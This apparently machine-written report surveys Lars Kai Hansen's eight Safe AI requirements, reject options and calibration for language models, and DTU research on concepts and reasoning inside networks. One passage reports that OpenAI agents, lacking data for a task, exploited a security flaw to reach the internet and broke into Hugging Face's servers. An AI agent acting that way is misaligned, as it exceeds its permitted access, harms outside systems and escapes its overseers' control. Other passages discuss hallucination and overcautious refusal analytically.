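# Lars Kai Hansen on ChatGPT and large language models in the Danish press

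## Who Lars Kai Hansen is and what he has asked of AI systems

Lars Kai Hansen is a professor of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. He works at DTU Compute, the department of applied mathematics and computer science at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU). In 2018 he brought a programme he calls Safe AI into Danish public debate. It consists of eight technical requirements that a responsible AI system should meet. Four years later, the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced language models to a mass public.

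According to DTU's profile of him, *Lars Kai Hansen*, Hansen took his master's degree and doctorate in physics at the University of Copenhagen, came to DTU in 1990 and has published more than 300 papers and other contributions. He heads the Section for Cognitive Systems. According to Sciencenews' *Lars Kai Hansen*, the section studies how people and computers process information, especially the signals that pass between them, such as sound, images and behaviour.

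He became known for two pieces of early work. In 1990 he helped introduce ensembles of neural networks, in which several networks learn the same task and the majority answer is used. If three networks each get 10% of cases wrong and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases, because at least two networks must be wrong at once. Real networks gain less, since those trained on the same data tend to get the same hard cases wrong. The other work was in brain imaging, where DTU credits him with the first decoding of brain states, meaning working out from a scan what the brain was doing, from PET in 1994 and from functional MRI in 1997. That research led to methods for showing what a machine learning model relies on and for quantifying its uncertainty, which are both concerns in Safe AI as well. He still supervises doctoral students, on projects that DTU has scheduled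 as far ahead as October 2028.

Hansen has also long written for lay readers. Around 2000, he and the physicist Benny Lautrup wrote an essay in Danish on brains and computers (Lautrup and Hansen, in *Hjernen i computeren*, "The brain in the computer"), which starts from the brain research of the 1990s.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Ole Winther, who holds professorships at both the University of Copenhagen and DTU, explained the training at a conference in April 2023, and Denmark's national encyclopedia summarised the talk in a white paper, lex.dk's *Videnssøgning, uddannelse og forskning* (2023). In the first stage the network works through a vast body of text from the internet, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that the words that actually came next become more probable.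 The network picks up the structure of language this way, but nothing in the exercise compares a sentence with the facts. In the second stage the developer hires people to rank the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they ranked highly. What comes out is a probable piece of text, and a probable piece of text can be false. The usual word for a fluent statement by a language model that is false or made up is a hallucination. Nothing in the wording gives it away, as the American lawyer Steven Schwartz discovered in 2023. He used ChatGPT to help write a court brief, and it supplied cases that did not exist. A fine followed, as The Week recounts in *What are AI hallucinations?*

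### The press record since November 2022

Searches for Hansen's name together with ChatGPT and *sprogmodel*, the Danish word for language model, and with the broadcaster DR, the engineering weekly Ingeniøren and the science site Videnskab.dk, found no interview or quotation on language models from after November 2022. The newspapers Politiken, Berlingske and Weekendavisen and the political site Altinget may have printed something, but no appearances have yet been confirmed, either on language models or on regulation, openness, concentration of power or catastrophic risk.

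Other DTU professors, including Winther and Søren Hauberg, have spoken up, and their views could easily be mistaken for Hansen's. Hauberg, Hansen's colleague at DTU Compute, was the subject of a sponsored article in Computerworld, *AI udvikler sig hurtigere, end vi kan nå at forstå den* (2026) ("AI is developing faster than we can understand it"), published on 10 September. He called the usual way of training AI models "a rather hope-based approach", because nobody knows whether the models have caught the patterns their developers wanted. He asked for far more systematic testing before AI takes over central tasks. Hansen had put testing at the top of his own list eight years earlier, but we can't infer from that what he thinks of the models Hauberg was discussing.

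### The eight requirements

What Hansen has said in public about AI in general is much better documented, in three texts written within seven months. The first was an article in the Danish magazine Mandag Morgen on 24 June 2018, under the title "Kunstig intelligens – dommedag eller Safe AI nu?" ("Artificial intelligence: doomsday or Safe AI now?"). On 23 November the same year he presented the programme in slides for the Danish Parliament's education and research committee, Hansen's *Hvad er kunstig intelligens?* (2018) ("What is artificial intelligence?"). The fullest version is a short DTU note of 10 January 2019, Hansen's *Hvad er Safe AI?* (2019), in which he comments on each requirement and cites the Mandag Morgen article as the earlier source. In the wording of 2019, lightly shortened, a Safe AI system:

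- is secure: it has passed tests and verification and withstands systematic, well-informed attacks;
- is self-aware: it understands its own role and uncertainty, and can for instance decline to act;
- can keep a secret: it has protection of privacy built in;
- has well-defined values: it is free of stereotypes and bias, and it understands emotions;
- has social skills: it understands social relations and what its user knows and can do;
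- understands power: it grasps the context and consequences of data and actions;
- is documented: it is transparent and communicative, and honours a "right to explanation";
- is open source: anyone can get at the methods, code and test results.

In his comments, Hansen explains most of these requirements in engineering terms, though half of them sound at first like qualities from a character reference. Under the first requirement, he distinguishes verification, which establishes that the system behaves as planned, from testing, a statistical analysis of what the system does and where its limits lie. People often confuse the two. He also asks for certified robustness against opponents who know the system well and use that knowledge to target their attacks.

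Privacy is the best grounded of the eight because systems can be held to a mathematical definition. Hansen points to differential privacy, a method for learning general patterns from personal data without exposing any one person. A randomised analysis M is differentially private at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results, P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]. With ε at 0.1, adding or removing your record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, so an outsider who sees the result learns very little about you. The drawback is added noise, and a smaller ε requires more of it.

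Hansen is a little more optimistic about values than his evidence allows. He writes that developers can make a system's decisions follow a specific set of values, and cites research on removing prejudice from classifiers and stereotypes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent words. The title of one paper he cites, "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker?", gives an example of such a stereotype. These techniques correct biases that somebody has already identified. They do not determine who picks the values, and Hansen does not address that question in the 2019 comment. He comes closer to an answer in his slides, where he defines Safe AI as responsible AI "under democratic control".

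Social skills are the vaguest of Hansen's requirements. He argues that Danish society rests on a high degree of trust in fellow citizens, companies and the state, so AI has to understand the people around it and communicate in a way that inspires trust. He cites a Google page about its search engine and a study of who uses Twitter, but neither would help an engineer decide whether a system met this requirement.

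The sixth requirement changed between the two versions. For the committee, Hansen wrote that Safe AI "understands balances of power" and added "digital self-defence", which suggests a tool to protect citizens against whoever holds more data. By January he had dropped self-defence, and the requirement was about a system's understanding of its own actions. He wanted to build this understanding on knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and the relations between them.

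### Documentation, auditing and open source

In the seventh requirement, Hansen writes that, contrary to what most people believe, it is in many cases technically possible to explain an AI system's decisions. He distinguishes between explaining how a module works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. For the first he cites a neural network that scores sleep stages from recordings of brain activity in a form people can interpret. For the second he cites a 2016 method by Ribeiro and colleagues that works on almost any classifier. To explain a single decision, the method makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to those results. The simple model's weights show which parts of the input mattered most. Hansen concludes from this that AI can meet the expectations written into the GDPR, the European Union's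 data protection law.

Both examples are systems that sort an input into one of a few categories. A chatbot's answer is hundreds of words long, with each word depending on the ones before it, and five years later Hansen's colleague Hauberg was much less confident about explaining such systems. "We can't do that yet," he said of explaining why ChatGPT hallucinates, in a DTU article by Krull and Kokkegård (2024), *Lyngby. 200-year-old math helps us understand AI*. Hauberg's group had adapted formulas from nineteenth-century map-making to separate real patterns in compressed data from patterns that the compression had created. That helped with models researchers use to look for structure in their data, but it could not correct errors in systems like ChatGPT. A reader who took Hansen's 2019 note as a promise about AI in general would have been disappointed by 2024, but the two professors do not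 strictly contradict each other, since Hansen wrote "in many cases" and was writing before ChatGPT existed.

Hansen's boldest claim in the note is that it is technically possible to audit the methods and effects of a commercial or public AI system in the same way that society today demands access to, and approval of, a company's financial and environmental accounts. He gives no reference for this claim, which holds better for effects than for methods. To audit effects, an auditor can run the system on chosen inputs and count what happens, for example whether it turns down equally qualified applicants at different rates. To audit methods, the auditor needs the code, the training data and the developer's records, which requires the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

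The comparison with accounts also fits language models less well than it fit the systems of 2019. A company's accounts cover a year that is over, and the auditor checks them against existing accounting rules. A language model accepts any text as input, so tests can only sample its behaviour, and the developer may replace the model a month after the auditor signs. Financial auditors also rely on samples, so an audit could still be useful, but the certificate would offer less assurance than the comparison implies.

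The last requirement, open source, would give the auditor part of what they need. Hansen wants methods, code and test results to be public because he says insight into design and testing strengthens democratic control, reduces errors and creates trust. His list doesn't include training data, which is consistent with the demand for privacy. Open source is also consistent with the first requirement, since a system that is safe only while its code stays secret would fail against the well-informed attackers he has in mind.

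He sees no conflict between openness and business, and his example is TensorFlow, a machine learning software library that Google gives away. This is rather weak evidence, because publishing a tool for building models is very different from publishing the models and test results behind Google's own products. Hansen could have used examples from DTU that his slides mention. Its English sentiment lexicon, a list for measuring emotion in text, is open source and widely used, and a new bachelor's degree in AI and data takes all its tools and materials from open sources.

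### Power, regulation and catastrophe in the 2018 programme

Hansen gives concentration of power more attention in the slides than in the note. He described recent history to the committee in three steps: from 1989, mobile phones and the web strengthened people's ability to communicate; from 1998, Google, Amazon and Facebook strengthened memory and access to data, goods and friends; and from an unspecified year, "20XX", technology would strengthen the intellect. Beside this last step he asked who sets the course. In the note he is more specific about the danger, writing that whoever knows people's private information can use it to steer their behaviour and spending, for unfair competitive advantage or for political control.

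His remedy was mostly to build capacity. He asked for a national Safe AI "offer" that would bring companies, the state, municipalities, the media and people at home up to the level of Widex, a Danish hearing-aid maker that had gone from basic research in 2015 to a product in 2018. He told the committee that DTU's introductory machine learning course now took more than 900 students a year, up from about 100 in the 2000s, and that his field was ready to grow further. This was partly a pitch for research money. He asked for little legal change. He treated the GDPR as a standard that good engineering could meet, and came closest to suggesting a new duty for developers in his comparison with company accounts.

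Catastrophic risk barely comes up. The title of the Mandag Morgen article presents "doomsday" as the alternative to Safe AI, but neither the slides nor the note describes such a scenario. None of the eight requirements is about people's ability to shut a system down. The programme only provides for a system to stop itself when it is too unsure to act.

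## Reliability, uncertainty and when a system should decline to answer

Without an interview to draw on, this report cannot say what Hansen thinks ChatGPT or any later language model does well, where it fails or how far people should trust it. But he has had a fairly exact idea since his research in the 1990s of how a system can decline to answer when it is too unsure. This matters for chatbots because their wrong answers read just like their right ones.

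### The veto in the 2019 note

The idea belongs to the second Safe AI requirement, on self-awareness. Hansen's comment on it starts with consciousness, which he calls a well-defined psychological concept. He describes it as the coordinated brain function that combines information from the senses and the body. Its purpose is to keep all parts of a system working on the same task and to give a rudimentary overall description of the situation, which the system can pass on to other intelligent systems. He wants an AI system to include its own uncertainty in that description, so that it can be grounds for a "veto" against *usikre handlinger*.

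The phrase is hard to translate because the Danish word *usikker* means both "unsafe" and "uncertain". A system needs some judgement of harm to veto unsafe actions, but only a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right to veto uncertain ones. Hansen's footnote supports the narrower reading, "uncertain". It cites "The error-reject tradeoff", a paper he published with colleagues in 1997, and in that line of research "reject" means that a system hands a case back instead of deciding it.

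### What a refusal costs and what it saves

A reject option is a rule that lets a system decline to answer when its confidence is too low. Each refusal avoids a possible error but also gives up a possible right answer. How well the rule works depends heavily on calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. A system is calibrated if P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p it reports, so 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right.

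Suppose a calibrated system is 95% sure of its answers to 80 questions and 55% sure of its answers to another 20. If it answers all 100, it will make 80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.45 = 13 errors on average. If it declines whenever its confidence is below 70%, it will answer 80 questions and get 4 wrong on average, an error rate of 5%. But it will leave 20 questions unanswered, 11 of which it would have got right on average.

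Now suppose the system has the same ability but reports 95% confidence on every question. The rule rejects no answers, so all 13 errors remain. A user who believed the 95% would expect five errors.

Calibration alone isn't enough. A system that gives 87% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, since 87 of its 100 answers are right, but the rule rejects nothing. The confidence also has to be lower on the questions the system tends to get wrong. If it is, some miscalibration does little harm. For example, a system that gives 99% confidence on the 80 easy questions and 80% on the 20 hard ones is overconfident, but raising the threshold to 90% brings the error rate back to 5%. Hansen's phrase about a system that understands its own uncertainty covers both properties without separating them.

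Somebody also has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a wrong answer. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal a penalty of d, answering at confidence p has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so declining is better whenever p is below 1 − d. A threshold of 70% therefore treats a refusal as 0.3 times as bad as an error. With that value, the rule in the example lowers the total penalty from 13 to 4 + 20 × 0.3 = 10. If a refusal is half as bad as an error, the same rule raises the total to 14, and answering everything would have been better. The model does not determine d, which is a judgement about the people who ask, and the 2019 note leaves open who should make it.

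### Why language models guess

The same arithmetic applies to language models, but developers have had reasons not to act on it. According to Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that training rewards models for guessing and not for expressing uncertainty. They compared the models to people taking a multiple-choice test, who score better by guessing than by leaving a blank.

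The 100 questions show how strong this incentive is. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing, the system that answers everything would score 87 points on average, and the one that declines when its confidence is below 70% would score 76. A developer who picks the higher-scoring system would therefore pick the one that makes 13 errors over the one that makes 4.

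The OpenAI researchers suggest adding an "I don't know" option to the tests. This only helps if the option scores higher than a wrong answer, because if both score zero, a guess still loses nothing. If each wrong answer loses two points, the order reverses. The system that answers everything gets 87 − 26 = 61 points, and the one that sometimes declines gets 76 − 8 = 68.

Erik Velldal, a professor of informatics at the University of Oslo, told Science Norway that this could reduce hallucinations if it becomes part of how developers evaluate models during training. He was less sure about essays and research summaries. If a summary makes 20 separate claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. A system that applies a rule to the whole answer would decline to give it, although 19 of the 20 claims are probably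 right. A better rule for long texts would be to mark the doubtful claims and keep the rest, but the system would then need a confidence estimate for each claim, which is harder to get than a single estimate for a multiple-choice answer.

Another objection is commercial. The researcher Wei Xing calculated from the OpenAI paper's data that a model following the paper's advice might open about a third of its replies with "I don't know", and predicted that users would abandon such a system. Velldal partly agrees. He would rather have a model admit that it doesn't know, but he thinks one that keeps refusing for fear of a mistake is not much use. Xing's point is best read as a claim about d, that a refusal may hurt a chatbot company nearly as much as an error because the customer can go to a competitor whose product always answers. This is only a forecast, and it is weakest for customers who check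 facts for a living.

### Finding the confidence and putting it into words

Hansen's requirement also assumes that the system has a measure of its own confidence. A program that sorts pictures into ten categories produces a probability for each category, and the largest can serve as its confidence. But a language model assigns probabilities to words. Velldal describes the models as "probability distributions over sequences of words, not databases of facts". If a true answer has five natural phrasings, they share its probability, and a false answer with one standard phrasing can be more probable than any one of them.

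A developer can get round this by asking the model to state a percentage, or by running the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. The second method resembles the ensembles that Hansen helped introduce in 1990, and it has a similar weakness, because a model that learned a falsehood in training may repeat it every time.

Jes Frellsen and Søren Hauberg now lead a project in Hansen's department on uncertainty in AI models. In DTU Compute's *DTU researchers aim to make AI less overconfident* (2025), Frellsen asks how a user is supposed to know when a convincing answer to a medical question is correct, and says that models "must be able to calculate and clearly express that uncertainty". This is very close to the 2019 self-awareness requirement. The difference is that the user must also be able to understand the uncertainty, whereas Hansen's comment mentions communication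 with other intelligent systems.

Even when a model's confidence estimate is good, readers can misunderstand the words used to express it. One reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%, so they may apply a different threshold from the one the developer intended. *ITU researcher wants to make AI more trustworthy*, from the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a project that aims to address this problem, with DTU Compute as a partner. Hannah Rohde of the University of Edinburgh will lead studies of how people interpret expressions of uncertainty, so that the model's phrasing can match its numerical confidence.

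Of Hansen's own research since ChatGPT, his work with a student, Holm, is closest to this subject. *Are GLLMs Danoliterate?* (Holm, 2024), a DTU master's thesis co-supervised by Hansen, presented a benchmark for how capable, calibrated, efficient, toxic and fair language models are in Danish. Holm worried that small languages would fall behind if people could only measure the models in English. In 2025 Holm, Hansen and Nielsen published a conference paper, *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*.

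Calibration is worth checking separately in Danish. Velldal says that models are more likely to go wrong on topics with little coverage in their training data, and there is far less Danish text than English. If a model gets more answers wrong in Danish but its confidence stays the same, a threshold that works in English will let more errors through. Still, these research publications are about measuring models and are not advice from Hansen on how far a Danish user should trust ChatGPT.

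### Errors on news questions

According to Science Norway, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK had language models answer news questions from public broadcasters' websites, and 45% of the answers contained significant errors, including invented articles with fake links.

NRK's figure can't show whether the models were overconfident, because that requires comparing how sure each answer sounded with whether it was right. It also doesn't show how much harm the errors would do, which determines how often a system should decline to answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the deadline to register to vote. They may lose their chance to vote if it gives the wrong date, whereas if it declines, they only have to check the election office's website. If declining is a twentieth as bad as a wrong answer, the chatbot should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right.

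Outdated answers are a particular problem for any such rule. A model may assign high confidence to a deadline that was correct two years ago, even if it was well calibrated when its developer last tested it. Looking the answer up works better than raising the confidence threshold. Velldal, too, credits most of the recent improvement in language models to internet searches and other external tools.

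### Hauberg's criticism and the limits of a veto

Hauberg has given the plainest account of the problem from the user's side, in the sponsored Computerworld article of September 2026 where he called training hope-based. Sponsored content deserves less weight than independent reporting, but his concern about uncertainty also appears in DTU Compute's account of his project.

Hauberg had recently asked a language model about matrix exponentials, and it answered that they were linear functions. A linear function maps zero to zero, but the exponential of the zero matrix is the identity matrix. Someone who knows the subject can therefore disprove the answer in one line, but a reader who doesn't could easily have built on it. Hauberg wanted the model to mark the statement as possibly correct but far from certain, rather than refuse to answer, so that he could filter the answers himself. That suits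 a professor of machine learning better than a first-year student, who may be unable to check the doubtful part. The anecdote also describes only one error, from a model Hauberg does not name, and errors are becoming less frequent, according to the article.

He was still calling the models a black box. In early 2024, with a new EU grant of 2 million euros, Hauberg had hoped that in perhaps "a couple of years' time" he could explain why chatbots hallucinate, according to DTU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The OpenAI researchers' account of test scores is only part of such an explanation. It gives a reason why training produces models that guess, but it doesn't identify what happened inside the network when it described a matrix exponential as linear.

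Hauberg's larger complaint is about how fast AI is being introduced. Makers of self-driving cars started in limited areas and under set conditions, and expanded as they and the authorities gained experience. This is a reject option on a larger scale, since the company declines every trip outside the area it has tested. Hauberg sees "the wild west" in language models and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, although he expects large gains from AI and doesn't object to enthusiasm.

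The double meaning of *usikker* also applies to agents. Hauberg's example is from July 2026. OpenAI's agents lacked the data for a task, so they exploited a security flaw to reach the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a large archive of AI data, to get it. He mainly concluded that OpenAI apparently can't manage ordinary system set-up. But he also warned that current agents have nothing like a moral compass, and he asked for technical mechanisms that limit what they may do and let people intervene when they overstep.

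A veto based on low confidence would probably not have helped at Hugging Face. The agents found a method that worked, and a well-calibrated estimate of their chance of completing the task might have been high. Hansen's veto would cover such a case only if *usikre handlinger* means unsafe actions, and then the system would have to recognise that it must not break in, however likely it is to succeed. Under another requirement in his 2019 note, Hansen asks that a system understand the consequences of its actions, but he gives no rule for when it should refuse because of them.

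## Understanding or pattern-matching

When Hansen asked in 2019 for systems that understand the consequences of their actions, he assumed that a machine can understand something. The Danish verb *forstår*, "understands", appears in four of his eight requirements. Many people in the debate about ChatGPT would say that a language model understands nothing. Hansen is not known to have said in an interview whether he agrees, or whether he thinks language models reason or could be conscious, but his earlier writing and later research are relevant to the question.

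The debate tends to mix up three claims. The first is that a language model predicts text. This is true of the first stage of training, but it settles very little, because good predictions can come from very different processes. A model that continues "17 × 24 =" with "408" may have memorised the answer or calculated it. The second is that the model has internal concepts, meaning stable patterns in its representations (the lists of numbers a neural network uses to encode an input) that stand for things like dogs or opposites and help produce the answer. Researchers can test this by looking inside the network. The third, for which there is no accepted test, is that the model has experience, meaning that being the model feels like something.

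### Consciousness and common sense before ChatGPT

Hansen defines consciousness as the brain's coordinating function, citing *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, a 2017 article by Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider. They distinguish two kinds of processing. In global availability, the brain selects a piece of information and makes it available to all its other functions, so a driver who notices the fuel light can mention it, remember it and look for a petrol station. In self-monitoring, the brain estimates how certain or mistaken it is. Both appear in Hansen's comment, the first as coordination and the second as the veto.

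Defined this way, machine consciousness is an engineering goal, and a well-calibrated reject option would be a small part of it. But the definition leaves out experience, which is what most people mean when they ask whether a chatbot is conscious. Hansen was right that psychologists can define the coordinating function well, but a machine with that function would not necessarily feel anything, and he did not claim that it would.

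ScienceNordic's *Is there someone behind the screen?* says that no researcher seriously believes AI is conscious yet, though researchers are deeply divided on whether it could be. The first claim is too strong, since Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, told the British radio station LBC in January 2025 that he thought AI was already conscious. The article is more convincing when it explains why talking to a chatbot can't settle whether it is conscious. Developers train chatbots to imitate people, so we should expect a chatbot to talk about its feelings whether or not it has any.

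Hansen's account of common sense is more ambitious than his account of consciousness. In the 2019 note, he says "knowledge graphs" is the technical name for the brain functions that in people are called memory, ready knowledge, common sense, experience and intuition. A graph can be general, like Wikipedia, or hold knowledge about one person or situation. He says knowledge graphs are "more than statistics" because they represent a physical understanding of cause and effect, and refers to *The Book of Why*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie.

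This overstates what knowledge graphs can do. A typical entry, such as (Copenhagen, capital of, Denmark), states a fact but not a cause. Pearl's causal diagrams are a different tool, built to predict what happens when somebody intervenes. Storms are more likely when a barometer reads low, so P(storm | low reading) is high. If you force the needle down, the weather stays the same, and P(storm | do(low reading)) is the ordinary chance of a storm. A knowledge graph can include a relation called "has cause", as Wikidata does, but that label alone doesn't let a system calculate the effect of moving the needle. Hansen's other example, the poker program DeepStack, does weigh the consequences of its moves, but by searching ahead through the game, not by consulting a graph of facts.

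Hansen had already turned the idea into a proposal in his November 2018 slides for the parliamentary committee. He told the members that they all used Google's knowledge graph, and set out a "mission" to build a Danish AI with common sense, based on a Danish knowledge graph. The ingredients were the Danish Wikipedia, Wikidata, other open sources and "calibrated values".

Language models have since undercut the main reason for building the graph. A model trained only on text can produce the statement that a glass will probably break if it falls on a stone floor, though nobody has entered this in a database. If the aim was a system that handles everyday questions in Danish, a hand-built graph was not necessary. The causal part of Hansen's argument holds up better. A model can repeat the many statements about causes found in text without being able to work out the effect of an intervention that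 nobody has described. Whether a given model can work out such effects needs testing case by case.

A graph also keeps some practical advantages. If an election office moves a deadline, an editor can correct one entry and see who changed it and when, whereas a language model stores the old date across a great many internal numbers. In 2018 the graph was supposed to supply the machine's common sense. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) describes a more modest use, in which the graph helps researchers find examples of a concept so that they can test whether a network has it.

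### Looking for concepts inside a network

In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's launch, Hansen won a Novo Nordisk Foundation grant for a project called "Cognitive spaces – Next generation explainability". The grant scheme supports established professors with new ideas in data science, according to DTU's *Lars Kai Hansen receives NNF Data Science Distinguished Investigator Grant*. The grant helped fund his two most informative studies on internal concepts and reasoning.

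The earlier one starts from the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. He proposed that people's natural concepts, the kind that many languages have words for and children pick up without much teaching, form convex regions in a mental space where similar things lie close together. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so whatever lies between two examples of a concept also belongs to that concept. If two shades are both red, for example, so are the shades between them. Gärdenfors argues that this makes concepts easier to learn from a few examples and easier to share with other people.

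Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, asked whether neural networks have such regions too. Hansen was one of the eight authors. They measured convexity in two ways:

- For Euclidean convexity, they took two inputs that the network put in the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their representations, and ran each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of points that end up in the same class.
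- For graph convexity, they linked each data point to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path along those links between two members of a class. The score is the share of points on the way that belong to the class. If a path passes through four points and three are in the class, it scores 0.75.

The graph measure allows for the possibility that a network's data lie on a curved surface. A straight line between two points can leave that surface, just as a straight line from Copenhagen to Tokyo would pass through the Earth.

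The group tested five networks, one each for photographs, spoken digits, data from wrist-worn motion sensors, images of blood cells, and text. The text network was the base version of RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained to fill in missing words, and its task was to sort about 18,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Randomly assigned labels would give a graph score of about 1 divided by the number of classes, or 5% for the newsgroups. All the scores were well above that baseline, and they generally rose when the researchers trained the networks further on their specific tasks.

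Part of this result follows from the mathematics. In its last layer, the classifier gives each class k a score w_k · x + b_k and picks the highest. If class k has the highest score at both x and y, it also has the highest score at every point on the line between them, because the difference between two such scores is linear. The last layer is therefore always convex in the Euclidean sense, as the authors prove. The informative results come from earlier layers and from the graph measure, where a perfect score isn't guaranteed.

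The group also tested Gärdenfors's idea that convexity helps learning. For each class, they compared its convexity before the extra training with the share of its examples that the network recognised afterwards. They call the association strong, but the correlations were only 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, with margins of 0.06, which accounts for 5 or 6% of the variation between classes. The association is very unlikely to be due to chance, but convexity would be a poor guide to which classes a network will learn well.

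This finding is decent evidence that networks organise what they learn into connected regions instead of storing examples one by one, but it does not necessarily show understanding. A simple linear classifier that counts words in newsgroup posts also has perfectly convex regions, and few people would say that it understands the posts. The study also defined its regions by the network's own classifications, so a network that consistently mistook wolves for dogs could still have a convex "dog" region that included wolves.

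*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) dealt with part of that gap by comparing image models with human judgements on a task of picking the odd one out of three. Agreement with people was highest in the middle layers. In the higher layers, the correlation between convexity and agreement could be strongly positive or strongly negative, so a model's convex concepts do not necessarily match human ones.

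Evidence from newer language models is more direct. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) describes patterns of activity, called concept vectors, for relations between words such as "antonym". Vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, so the pattern depended mostly on the concept rather than the wording. But a model could have the vector for the right concept and still give the wrong answer. This complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the concept is missing, and finding the concept doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

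### Does a reasoning model do something different?

Representing a concept falls well short of reasoning. Many recent language models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and they write more when the problem is harder. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) investigated whether these models merely run the same process for longer on harder problems.

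As the model wrote, they recorded its representation at every tenth token (a word or piece of a word). The recordings form a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. Directness is the straight-line distance from the start of the path to its end, divided by the path's total length, so a perfectly straight path scores 1.

Length alone lowers a path's directness score. Someone who takes n steps in random directions ends up roughly √n steps from the start, so directness is about 1/√n, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Hard problems produce longer answers, so those answers would look less direct even if nothing else changed. The researchers therefore estimated how directness depends on answer length, subtracted that effect, and checked whether the remainder still varied with difficulty.

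They measured difficulty with a model by the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, in which the odds of solving a problem are e^(θ − b), where θ is the solver's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. They estimated both from the results of 32 language models on 1,500 problems, 500 each in programming, mathematics and logic. They then compared six models with reasoning training to similar models without it.

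Before the correction, the typical correlation between difficulty and directness for reasoning models in programming was −0.73. Afterwards it was +0.41, so harder problems tended to have straighter paths than their length would predict. The table gives the corrected figures. Its last column gives a comparison calculated from the abilities that Gjølbye and colleagues report for one pair, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its matched ordinary Qwen model.

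| Problems | Corrected correlation, reasoning models | Corrected correlation, ordinary models | Odds of solving the same problem, reasoning model relative to ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 | 12.6 times |
| Logic | +0.26 | +0.24 | 2.3 times |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 | 0.7 times |

The title of the paper fits the programming results much better than the others. On the logic puzzles, both groups of models showed the same pattern, and in mathematics the difference was small. In all six pairs, reasoning training also improved ability most in programming. The training may change the process where it helps, or weak models may struggle with hard programming problems and the paths may reflect that. The gap remained when the researchers looked at correct and incorrect answers separately, which is evidence against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out.

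Three other language models labelled the written steps sentence by sentence. In most of the reasoning models, the pattern in programming accompanied changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty, though in Phi-4-Reasoning it accompanied checking the work. These labels describe only what the models wrote, so they can't establish that the models have the self-monitoring Hansen asked for in 2019. A sentence such as "this may be wrong" can come from a real estimate of error or from imitation of people who write that way. The paper also doesn't establish what causes the straighter paths, and it cautions that the geometry is not a direct measure of reasoning quality. Tracing the paths required access to the models' internal numbers, so the paper covers only open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

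### Parrots, steam engines and a new algorithm

Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen who works on language models and philosophy, has asked what it would take for a model to know something. In *Hvorfra ved vi, hvad en sprogmodel ved?* ("How do we know what a language model knows?"), he describes why many philosophers dislike the question. They say that knowing that something is the case typically requires a theory of the world and a justification, and that a language model has neither. They see it as a parrot that mechanically combines bits of text.

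In a set of lecture slides, Søgaard answers several such objections. Some critics say that understanding the word "philosopher" also requires consciousness or joint attention (two people attending to the same thing together). He replies that these requirements don't match our intuitive idea of understanding, gain us nothing and complicate our concepts. His reply separates understanding from experience, much as Hansen's functional definition of consciousness does.

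Another objection is that a low standard would count too many things as understanding. Watt's centrifugal governor, a pair of spinning weights that slows a steam engine when it runs too fast, responds correctly to its surroundings, so it might meet such a standard. Søgaard says the governor doesn't understand, because it may have a model but it doesn't have a world model. That seems right for the governor, which tracks a single quantity, but it leaves open how much of the world a model must cover. Evidence of separate concepts, such as convex regions, also doesn't show that a network has connected them into a world model.

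Gärdenfors himself thinks that AI cannot think, and the convexity results are compatible with that view. He proposed convexity as a feature of human concepts that makes them easy to learn and communicate, and a system can share that feature without sharing whatever else thinking requires. But the results do rule out the argument that machines cannot think because their concepts lack this geometry.

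Anna Rogers, a language model researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, has called for a reality check on claims about these systems. She and Sasha Luccioni argue in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2024) that researchers can't credit a model with a new ability unless they know what was in its training data. If a bar exam question and its answer were on the internet, a model that answers correctly may only be recalling the answer. This is a strong objection to many impressive test scores, since the largest developers rarely disclose their training data.

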